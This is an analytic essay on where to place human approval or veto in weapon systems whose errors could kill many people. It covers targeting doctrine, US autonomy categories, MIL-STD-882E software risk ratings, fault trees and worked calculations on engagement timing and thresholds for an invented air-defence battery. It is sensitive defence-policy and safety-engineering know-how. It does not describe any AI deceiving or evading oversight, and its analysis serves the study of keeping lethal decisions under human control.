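# Placing human control in military systems whose failure could cause mass casualties

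## What human control means in a weapon system, and which failures kill many people

Human control of a weapon system means that people do part of an attack themselves, above all choosing what to attack, while computers do the rest. Air-defence systems that can fire on their own date from the Cold War, and militaries now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose targets on the ground. Most errors in such systems do little harm, but a few could kill everyone aboard an airliner, everyone in a school, or the population of a city.

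Designers and commanders of these systems have to decide which steps a machine may take alone. They also have to decide where to put control points, where a person can approve, refuse, limit or stop what the system does. Human decisions at these points take time, and a crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds.

### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People and machines can divide these steps between them, as in a hypothetical strike where a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher hidden somewhere near a village.

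**Find.** People have to start the chain by telling the sensors what to look for and where. A drone films the roads, and software flags a long vehicle under some trees. An analyst can dismiss the flag or pass it on. At this stage the vehicle is only a potential target.

**Fix.** The staff turn more sensors on the vehicle to identify it and locate it exactly. Software can combine video, radar and radio intercepts to label the vehicle a "launcher", with a confidence score. A person can ask for a second look from another aircraft, or rule that the evidence falls short of the standard for identification. This is the best stage to discover that the vehicle is really a lorry carrying water pipes. The staff also estimate how long the target will stay exposed, which determines how much time they have for the remaining steps.

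**Track.** Following a moving object is tedious work that suits a machine, but if a truck passes under a bridge, the software may pick up a different truck on the far side. Under Air Force doctrine, staff who lose the track return to the fix step, and sometimes to the find step.

In the **target** step, staff officers check the strike against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Software can do the blast calculation and match weapons to the target in moments, but the U.S. Air Force warns that this step can still take the longest because it has so many requirements.

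To **engage**, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand. The machine can time the shot and steer the missile. With some weapons, a person can still abort the attack while the missile is in flight.

**Assess.** Sensors observe the target area again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person decides whether to strike again or, if the wreck shows that the vehicle was carrying water pipes, to stop attacking similar-looking vehicles.

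In practice, the staff may have only minutes for a fleeting target, so they run several steps in parallel. When the aircraft that spots the target also carries the weapon, find and fix can happen almost together, and target and engage can proceed without a long approval process. A control point can disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove it. A person who approves the strike at the fourth step usually relies on a label from the second, so the approval adds little if nobody has questioned that label.

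### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

The first arrangement works by consent, so the system attacks only if a person approves. The second works by veto, so it attacks unless a person stops it. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, offers both. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operator must authorise an engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it.

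The crew, radar and missiles are the same in both modes, but the effect of doing nothing is different. An operator may be distracted, cut off by jamming, or still trying to identify an object on the radar screen. During that delay, a system that requires consent holds its fire, while one that allows only a veto shoots. The time available to use a veto therefore limits how much control it gives the operator.

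Even when a weapon has nobody in or on the loop, people still decide when and where to launch it and what limits to set. US Department of Defense policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

American doctrine has begun to move towards the veto. In June 2026 Bloomberg journalists reviewed a revision of the US military's joint targeting doctrine, approved that April. Their story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the revision describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational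 decisions. That reply is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, not future systems.

### The three categories in US policy

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, categorizes these systems by who selects the target.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles, then dives on its target and explodes). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, human pilots largely flew the earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive.

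A weapon in this category may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and home in, so long as the operator decides what it attacks. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Because such a missile cannot guarantee by itself that its seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on, the crew relies on tactics and procedures to make that likely.

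A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the Pentagon's wording whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby, based on the original selection.

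An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies because it searches for enemy radars and attacks the ones it detects without an operator having to choose each one.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot in automatic mode is an example.

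Analysts often match these categories to whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with in the loop, operator-supervised with on the loop, and autonomous with out of the loop. The match is loose because the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon it calls "autonomous" may have a trained crew watching it and able to stop it.

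A weapon's category also depends on how it is used, not just on its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target. That makes the Altius semi-autonomous in use, though different orders could change its category.

The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. A decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people but does not fire, can therefore shape a strike without falling into any of the three categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons against them should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. The choice of target does increasingly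 happen in such software, though the directive's test would already cover software that selects and engages targets with no operator involved, if the Pentagon treated it as a weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, so it is worth checking whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 wording.

American safety engineers use "semi-autonomous" in a second sense. In Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, it is one of several ratings of how much control software has over a hazard. The rating applies when software controls the hazard but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, regardless of who chose the target. A launcher that picks its own targets is autonomous under the directive, but an engineer might rate its software semi-autonomous if a separate device has time to block a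 dangerous shot. A homing missile is semi-autonomous under the directive if a person chose its target, but its software may not qualify under the standard if no safety mechanism can stop the missile in its last seconds.

### Mistaken and missed engagements

A mistaken engagement is an attack on something that should not have been attacked, whoever or whatever made the error. The term is broader than the Department of Defense's "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an officer approves a strike that kills the people in a building he wrongly believes is a barracks, the engagement is mistaken, but in one sense it is not unintended, because he hit the building he meant to hit.

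A missed engagement is a failure to stop a real attacker in time. It can also kill many people if the missile that gets through hits a barracks or an apartment block.

Consider an invented air-defence battery beside a civil air route. Its software gives every radar track a threat score *s*, and the battery fires when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Two error rates follow:

- mistaken engagements: P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the aircraft is harmless)
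- missed engagements: P(*s* < *t*, given that the aircraft is an attacker)

Raising *t* never increases the first rate and never reduces the second. Both can be zero at the same *t* only if every attacker scores higher than every harmless aircraft. That is unrealistic, because an airliner may stray off its route with a broken transponder, and an attacker may deliberately fly like an airliner. Even with a low error rate, a battery that sees thousands of airliners for each attacker can make more mistaken engagements than correct ones.

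Waiting has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Another half-minute of tracking may show that the aircraft is climbing away, but it may also use up the last chance to intercept. By contrast, better information from a second sensor or a working line to air traffic control separates the two groups of scores and can lower both error rates, if it arrives in time.

The Pentagon's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which rules out avoiding mistakes by never firing. The directive gives no number for "acceptable". The right number surely differs between a gun that can hit one drone and a missile that can bring down an airliner, so someone has to set it for each system.

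### Failures that kill many people

Three kinds of mistaken engagement stand out for the number of people that one decision can kill.

- An air-defence crew, or its automatic system, takes an airliner for an attacker and shoots it down with everyone aboard.
- A planned strike hits a crowded civilian building that the attackers have taken for a military one, the concern raised by the strike beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which according to NDTV killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school.
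- A national leader receives a false warning of a nuclear attack and launches nuclear weapons in reply.

Small errors can also add up to mass casualties when one fault repeats across many attacks before anyone stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous systems, examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) cites his image of the runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger.

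If *u* weapons share a fault, each makes *r* mistaken attacks an hour, and people need *T* hours to notice and stop them all, the runaway failure will produce about *u* × *r* × *T* mistaken attacks, or fewer if the weapons run out of ammunition. In a hypothetical case, if ten launchers each make six mistaken attacks an hour and their commanders stop them after half an hour, the total is 30. Commanders can reduce any of these three quantities. For example, they can stagger a software update so that fewer weapons share a new fault, or assess the first strikes before they allow more. They can also load fewer missiles, which lowers the maximum number of attacks.

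Algorithmic errors can spread faster and more widely than human errors, a difference that an article in Common Dreams compares to tweeting versus mailing a letter. The comparison overstates the difference, because people share faults too. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Hawley concludes that in both cases the crews did what the army had trained them to do. Requiring a person's consent for every shot slows a runaway failure, but stops it only if the person can tell that the machine is wrong.

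A veto is more useful against repeated failures than against a single catastrophic one. An operator who halts a faulty missile battery after its first shot prevents all the later ones, but cannot save the passengers if that shot was at an airliner and the missile is already too close to abort.

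## Listing the possible failures and rating the software's part in them

Designers need to know which failures a control point has to stop before they can decide where to put it. American weapons programmes list those failures under Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). For software, engineers name a hazard, rate how bad the result could be, decide how much control the software has, look up an index in a table, and then do the analysis and testing required for that index.

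### Naming the hazard and rating its severity

The battery and all its figures are invented. It defends a military base beside a civil air route, where each airliner carries 180 people. Its radar follows everything that flies nearby, and its track-classification software labels each track as an airliner, a friendly military aircraft or an attacker. The launchers fire at tracks labelled as attackers.

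Engineers call an event a mishap if it unintentionally kills or injures people, or damages property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. Here the mishap is the loss of an airliner, and the hazard is that the software labels an airliner as an attacker while the launchers are ready to fire. This hazard could arise because the airliner's transponder (the radio that reports its identity) failed, the radar swapped two tracks that crossed, or a programmer made an error.

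Engineers find hazards by studying past accidents, similar systems, the displays and controls that people use, and every phase of the system's life, including training. A simulated attack used in training is dangerous if someone runs it with live launchers connected. The list also needs to include failure to fire at a real attacker, which can happen if the software labels the attacker as an airliner.

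The standard has four severity categories. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Shooting down an airliner falls in this category. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm.

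The scale's top severity category covers any accident that kills someone, whether it kills one soldier, 180 passengers or the population of a city. It also covers the loss of a $10 million radar with nobody near it. This grouping may be reasonable in an ordinary programme, where one death is already too many, but it cannot help anyone choose between a design that might kill one person and a design that might kill a thousand. A programme can use a different scale if its service formally approves it, so a missile programme could divide the top category by number of deaths. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites a precedent for adapting the scale, in which researchers wrote new severity categories for harms from language models.

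### Rating how much control the software has

For hardware, engineers rate risk by combining severity with probability. A catastrophic mishap counts as a medium risk even when its odds are below about one in a million, and engineers can remove that rating only by eliminating the hazard. They can rarely estimate a usable probability for software failures. Engineers can measure how often worn valves fail by observing thousands of them, but a programming error produces the same failure whenever the same inputs occur, and a record without failures shows little about inputs that have not occurred yet.

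Engineers rate how much control the software has over the hazard by assigning it one of five software control categories. They then combine that category with the hazard's severity to find a criticality index, where 1 calls for the most work.

| Software control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 |
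| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 |
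| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

Software is formally defined as "autonomous" if it has control "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity". "Semi-autonomous" software allows time for "independent safety mechanisms" to intervene.

One explanatory note in the semi-autonomous category seems to contain an error. The note covers software that tells an operator to act at once, on the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the response. Read literally, this means the operator has too little time. The drafters presumably meant the reverse, so an engineer who puts the battery in this category should have to show that the operator has time to intervene.

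The index sets the "level of rigor", meaning how deeply the team must examine the software. At index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conducts in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. If the team skips any of the work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk.

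The Pentagon has amended the standard since 2012 but does not appear to have replaced it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes Change 1, issued that September. The amendment added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it, but Hales lists no change to the severity scale or the software tables. The plan behind the amendment had called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch, which would give an operator a later chance to veto the strike.

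DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the current text of the standard, and that a full revision, 882F, depends on a recommendation from a Pentagon working group and approval by a standards council. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still using 882E with Change 1 in its safety instructions. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), an August paper on risk in defence systems, cites the 2023 version.

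### What a human veto changes

If the battery fires on the software's label and nobody can stop it, the software is autonomous and its index is 1. If the designer adds a stop button that works independently of the software, and the operator has time to use it, the software becomes semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1. The same button would change the index from 1 to 2, which is less critical, if the worst possible result were an injury rather than a death.

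Adding only a human veto therefore doesn't reduce the work on the software. The team must still examine everything down to the code, as it would if there were no operator. The veto may still save an airliner, but the index measures only how much checking the software needs, not the chance of a mishap.

Requiring consent for each shot does not by itself lower the index either. The redundant category requires someone or something other than the software to complete the command, and it also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An operator who approves a shot by reading the software's own label meets only the first requirement.

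To reach index 2, the designer might add a separate receiver that blocks the launchers when it picks up an airliner's transponder. The receiver would not protect an airliner whose transponder had failed, so the battery would also need another source, such as live data from civil air traffic control. Even then, at index 2 the team could skip only the analysis of the code.

The standard also ranks remedies by how well they work. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices, then add warnings. Procedures and training come last, together with signs and protective equipment. For the battery, the options might run as follows:

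1. Put the launchers where their missiles cannot reach the air route.
2. Restrict the directions and heights at which they can fire.
3. Add a device that blocks a launch at a probable airliner.
4. Sound an alarm when the evidence about a track conflicts.
5. Train the crew to question the label.

A veto usually relies on the last two, because the operator has to notice a warning and then react correctly. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic hazards. But the stronger remedies also have drawbacks. If the launchers can never fire into the air route, an attacker who learns of the restriction can fly along that route.

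### How much damage before a person regains control

Since the top severity category has no upper limit, designers need another way to rank the failures within it by severity. Scharre proposes "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the weapon's power, the delay before correction, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the area within reach.

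He compares two weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile, which a crew launches at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and mistook civilian equipment for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more time to find a wrong target and could search a much larger area, but each weapon could hit only one target. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

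Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control but still be capable of a much larger disaster. He also warns that a person supervising a very fast machine may have only "the illusion of control".

The battery allows a rough calculation. Suppose its software starts to label every airliner as an attacker while the battery is in automatic mode. The launchers fire four missiles a minute, and the crew stop them 90 seconds after the first launch:

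- 4 launches a minute × 1.5 minutes = 6 launches
- 6 launches × 180 people = 1,080 deaths at worst

One missile leaves every 15 seconds, so the crew press the button just before the seventh.

At most 1,080 people could die aboard aircraft, and only if each of the six missiles destroyed a different full airliner. There may be fewer than six airliners within range, and two missiles may hit the same one. The figure does not include anyone killed by falling wreckage.

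The limit is more useful for comparing designs. If the crew could stop the battery in 45 seconds, the limit would fall to three launches and 540 deaths. If the battery paused after its first shot and waited for consent, the limit would fall to 180 deaths, provided the crew refused the second shot. A second battery with the same faulty software would double the limit. The severity category is the same in every case, and the software's index would not fall unless the designer also added independent protection.

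The pause has a drawback, because an enemy who fires six missiles at the base will not wait while the crew assess the first interception. Risk also depends on a failure's probability as well as its damage potential, as Scharre points out, so a rare failure that could kill 1,080 people may be preferable to a frequent one that kills 180.

### A fault tree with the operator in it

Engineers can estimate how often a mishap will happen with a fault tree. They put the mishap at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An AND joins events that must all happen, and an OR joins events of which any one is enough. A small tree for the battery, with an operator who holds a veto, looks like this:

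- **The battery shoots down an airliner** if the software labels it an attacker AND the operator fails to stop the launch.
  - **The software labels it an attacker** if the radar track is false OR the software misreads a correct track.
  - **The operator fails to stop the launch** if the operator misjudges the track OR runs out of time OR the stop button fails.

The two barriers in this tree are the software's correct classification and the operator. If they fail independently, engineers can multiply their probabilities of failure to get the chance that both fail. Suppose that, for every 1,000 airliners that stray off the route, the radar gives a false track for one and the software misclassifies a correct track for another. The software then mislabels about 2 in 1,000. If the operator fails to stop one wrong launch in ten, the battery shoots down about 2 stray airliners in 10,000.

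That calculation fails if the operator looks at the same radar track as the software. A false track, perhaps one that shows the airliner diving at the base, can then deceive both. Let *T* be a false track that deceives both, *S* an error by the software alone and *O* a failure by the operator alone. The tree becomes:

(*T* or *S*) and (*T* or *O*) = *T* or (*S* and *O*)

The false track now causes the mishap by itself. *S* and *O* happen together about 1 time in 10,000 (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10), but *T* happens 10 times in 10,000. The battery therefore shoots down about 11 stray airliners in 10,000, more than five times the first estimate, although the operator is no more careless than before.

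Better training reduces only *O*. Even if the operator never made an independent mistake, the risk would still be 10 in 10,000, because the screen would still show a false track. An independent check is better because an operator who identifies the airliner from air traffic control's data doesn't rely on the screen. A false track then no longer causes both barriers to fail, and the risk returns to about 2 in 10,000.

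Checking that two sources are independent takes some work. A second screen that displays the first radar's track still relies on the first radar, and a data link added later may join two previously separate sources without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to follow the standard's advice to re-rate older software when a programme connects it to a larger system.

The software's failure rate is usually the least well-supported number in the fault tree. A presentation on fault trees published by the National Defense Industrial Association recommends that engineers set the probability of a software failure to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. A designer with no evidence about the software is therefore relying entirely on the operator. With the probability set to 1 and an operator who has independent data, the battery would shoot down one stray airliner in ten.

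### Accidents that nobody listed

A fault tree contains only the failures its makers thought of. Scharre's wider argument draws on normal-accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict. The parts are also "tightly coupled", so a failure in one spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.

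At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, but its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck relief valve after two hours and 20 minutes. They were in much the same position as an operator who sees the same false radar track as the software, because the instruments they needed to diagnose the failure were part of it.

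Weapons software creates many opportunities for such combinations. According to figures that Scharre collected, rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but testing may not find the dangerous ones. Eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment.

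The claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" is weaker than it sounds, because any event with a fixed chance above zero will almost certainly happen eventually. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance each day is inevitable in this sense, but the average wait is about 2,700 years. Perrow's theory is harder to answer where it holds that engineers often cannot work out the real chance in advance, because their calculations leave out the combinations of failures they missed.

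Researchers who study high-reliability organisations dispute this pessimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people ran complex and dangerous systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let whoever sees a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. NASA's space shuttle software also supports their view. Scharre reports that teams of engineers removed every known error from its roughly 500,000 lines of code, though he considers the same effort unfeasible for a system with millions of lines.

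The two schools disagree partly over redundancy. An extra check can catch an error, but it also adds a part that can fail or mislead, as the indicator lights did at Three Mile Island. The schools also draw on organisations with different amounts of practice. A carrier's crew launch and land aircraft constantly, so they can see and correct small mistakes, whereas an air-defence crew may never face a real attack before the day they have to decide in seconds. The airliners that pass every day do give the battery's crew one source of regular practice. With the launchers disconnected, they can record every airliner the software labels as an attacker and trace the cause.

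## Working out whether a person has time to decide

A control point is useful only if a person can decide there before the chance to act has passed. Designers can estimate how long that person has. They start with the time until the last useful launch, the latest moment at which an interceptor can launch and still stop the attacker far enough away. They then subtract the time the machines need to detect the object, classify it and launch the interceptor. The remainder, which can be negative, is the time budget.

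### The time budget for one missile

Suppose the invented battery's radar first sees a missile 25 km from the base, and the battery must stop it at least 5 km out. The interceptor averages 800 m/s, so it needs 6.25 seconds to fly 5 km. The machine steps take 20 seconds in all. If the missile flies straight at the base at *v* metres per second, the budget in seconds is:

20,000 ÷ *v* − 6.25 − 20

| | Missile at 250 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
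|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 25 km to 5 km | 80 s | 23.5 s |
| Interceptor flies out to 5 km | −6.25 s | −6.25 s |
| Time until last useful launch | 73.75 s | 17.3 s |
| Machine steps | −20 s | −20 s |
| Left for a person | about 54 s | about −3 s |

The crew does not have time to approve each shot against the faster missile. Automatic fire would also be late, because the interceptor would launch about three seconds after the last useful moment and meet the missile just under 4 km from the base. A designer who switches to automatic mode therefore also has to shorten the machine steps or accept a closer interception.

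A positive time budget may still be too short. In 54 seconds the operator has to notice the alert, understand the track, check it against independent information, decide and press a button. If calling air traffic control takes a minute, the operator cannot use that check. The budget also depends on the radar detecting the missile at 25 km, and a missile flying low behind a ridge may not appear until it is much closer.

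Some crews have had less time. In 2023 and 2024 the American destroyer Carney defended ships in the Red Sea against missiles that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, reports the captain's estimate that responding to a ballistic missile took between nine and 20 seconds. In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was coming towards them and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck. Trained people can evidently take part in a very short engagement, but this crew had narrow questions to answer, and a ballistic missile doesn't fly like an airliner. A cruise missile at 250 m/s flies at about an airliner's cruising speed, so the crew of the invented battery may need most of their 54 seconds to tell the two apart.

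### How sure the crew must be before they fire

Suppose a missile that gets through kills 40 people at the base, while a mistaken shot kills the 180 people aboard an airliner. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, and assume that the interceptor always hits. Holding fire then costs an average of 40*p* lives, and firing costs 180(1 − *p*). Firing costs fewer lives only if:

40*p* > 180(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 180 ÷ 220, or about 0.82

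Even when the track is three times as likely to be an attacker as an airliner (a 0.75 probability of an attacker), firing would lead to 45 deaths on average, compared with 30 if the crew held fire.

The threshold depends heavily on how many people the missile threatens. If it threatened 400 people instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 0.31, and the crew would fire at some tracks that were probably airliners. Few people would accept that, which suggests that counting expected deaths is not enough. By that count, killing 180 passengers is no worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing 180 soldiers, and the law of war plays no part.

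*p* depends on how common attackers are as well as on the software's label, so the same label can justify a shot during a war but not on an ordinary day. In the earlier fault tree, the software mislabelled about 2 in every 1,000 stray airliners. Suppose it also recognises every attacker. If the battery sees one attacker for every 1,000 stray airliners, the software will label one attacker and about two airliners hostile, so *p* is only about 0.33. If the battery sees one attacker for every 100 stray airliners, *p* rises to about 0.83, just enough to fire.

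A crew that passes the threshold early can keep watching the track until the last moment when launching an interceptor would still be useful. The main thing they lose by waiting is the chance to fire again if the first interceptor misses.

### Consent compared with veto

That lost chance is one reason why a battery that waits for consent may stop fewer missiles. Suppose it intercepts 80% of attackers under consent and 90% under veto. People stop 90% of mistaken shots under consent but only 50% under veto. Let *f* be the share of airliners among the tracks that the software labels hostile. The average number of deaths for each such track is:

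- consent: 0.2 × 40 × (1 − *f*) + 0.1 × 180 × *f*
- veto: 0.1 × 40 × (1 − *f*) + 0.5 × 180 × *f*

Compared with consent, a veto saves an average of 4 lives for every real attacker but leads to 72 more deaths for every airliner. The expected number of deaths is the same under both when *f* is 4 ÷ 76, or about 5%.

| Airliners among tracks labelled hostile | Deaths per 100 such tracks, consent | Deaths per 100 such tracks, veto |
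|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810 | 486 |
| 5% | 850 | 830 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,260 |

The break-even share depends heavily on the interception rate under consent. If the battery intercepted 85% of attackers under consent instead of 80%, with everything else the same, the break-even share would fall from about 5% to 2.7%. At 70%, it would rise to 10%. A few live trials could not distinguish between these rates, so a commander who chooses veto because "only 4% of the labels are wrong" is relying on a break-even share that nobody knows well enough.

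Patriot has at least a small wartime sample. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That is far above the battery's break-even share. But these were military jets, and with two people aboard each instead of the 180 on an airliner, the same formula gives a break-even share of about 83%. Counting only lives would therefore have favoured the veto even with Patriot's record. A commander who can defend using a mode over a battlefield closed to civil traffic may be unable to defend using it beside an air route.

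For the missile at 850 m/s, a person's consent comes too late for an intercept. If the designer can shorten the machine steps enough for an intercept without consent, the choice is between automatic fire and no fire, and the threshold of 0.82 applies again. Speed is then useful evidence that the target is not an airliner, because no airliner flies at 850 m/s, but the danger is that the track itself is false.

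### The military case for speed

The strongest case for automation is a saturation attack, in which the enemy fires more missiles than people can handle. If six missiles arrive together at 250 m/s, an operator who deals with them in turn has nine seconds for each. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but thinks large ballistic missile attacks clearly require a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who distrust the machine and interfere too much can cause a missed engagement.

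Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a close defence against missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track. At close range, the crew may have only seconds to decide. The missile in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) was about seven seconds from the ship if it was flying at 250 m/s. An analyst told the paper that it remained to be seen how well crews and systems would cope with coordinated salvos.

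Jamming is a separate reason for autonomy, because a weapon that needs an operator's approval by radio cannot attack once the enemy has cut the link. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, points to Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems, and to a possible war in the Pacific without reliable communications. He thinks human judgement before launch is enough. That is reasonable for a missile fired at warships far from civilian traffic, but less so where the scene may change after launch, because the person who judged it cannot reassess it.

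The enemy may also automate. If one side needs two minutes to approve an attack and the other needs 20 seconds, the slower side may lose its launchers before it uses them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a version of this argument in March 2026 while explaining his dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond, and a laser that protected sleeping soldiers from drones. He considered automatic fire at the missile low-risk because the interception would happen in space.

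Ninety seconds may be enough time for a person to decide, depending on how much of it the other steps take. It is longer than the slower missile's whole flight to the 5 km line. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he refused to negotiate case by case because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic, which contests parts of his account, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides seem to have been closest on the cases with a deadline of seconds, and furthest apart on uses that nobody had yet described.

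Supporters and critics of autonomy agree more about where it works best than the public argument suggests. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader who wants people to keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Patriot's history fits this view. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to intercept incoming nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost nothing else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. The engineers kept that logic for Patriot, which works in lower, busier airspace, where a computer is more likely to misidentify a track.

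### Deadlines that people set

Some deadlines are physical, such as the last moment when a launch would still be useful, and no officer can move them. Others are set by people. If a staff plans to approve 200 targets before dawn, the commander who set that deadline can postpone the attack, shorten the list or assign more reviewers. The compressed timetable before the Minab strike was also set by people. A fleeting target, such as a mobile launcher, falls between the two, because the enemy decides when it will drive away, but the staff may be able to find it again tomorrow.

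Designers can test a deadline by asking what would happen if the reviewer took ten more minutes. The missile would hit the base, whereas a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years would usually just happen later. Delay can still be a disadvantage, since commanders may want to hit many targets at once before the enemy disperses. They should then weigh the benefit of striking sooner against the mistakes that haste will cause, as the battery's crew weigh the lives at the base.

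Much of the current push for speed concerns decisions without a physical deadline. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That passage is about how fast the military adopts AI, not how fast weapons fire, but the department also tells project leaders to report monthly on how quickly their systems complete an operational cycle. One of these projects scans intelligence continuously and gives commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department states that the software does not select or strike targets by itself, so it is a decision-support system, and no incoming weapon requires its options within seconds.

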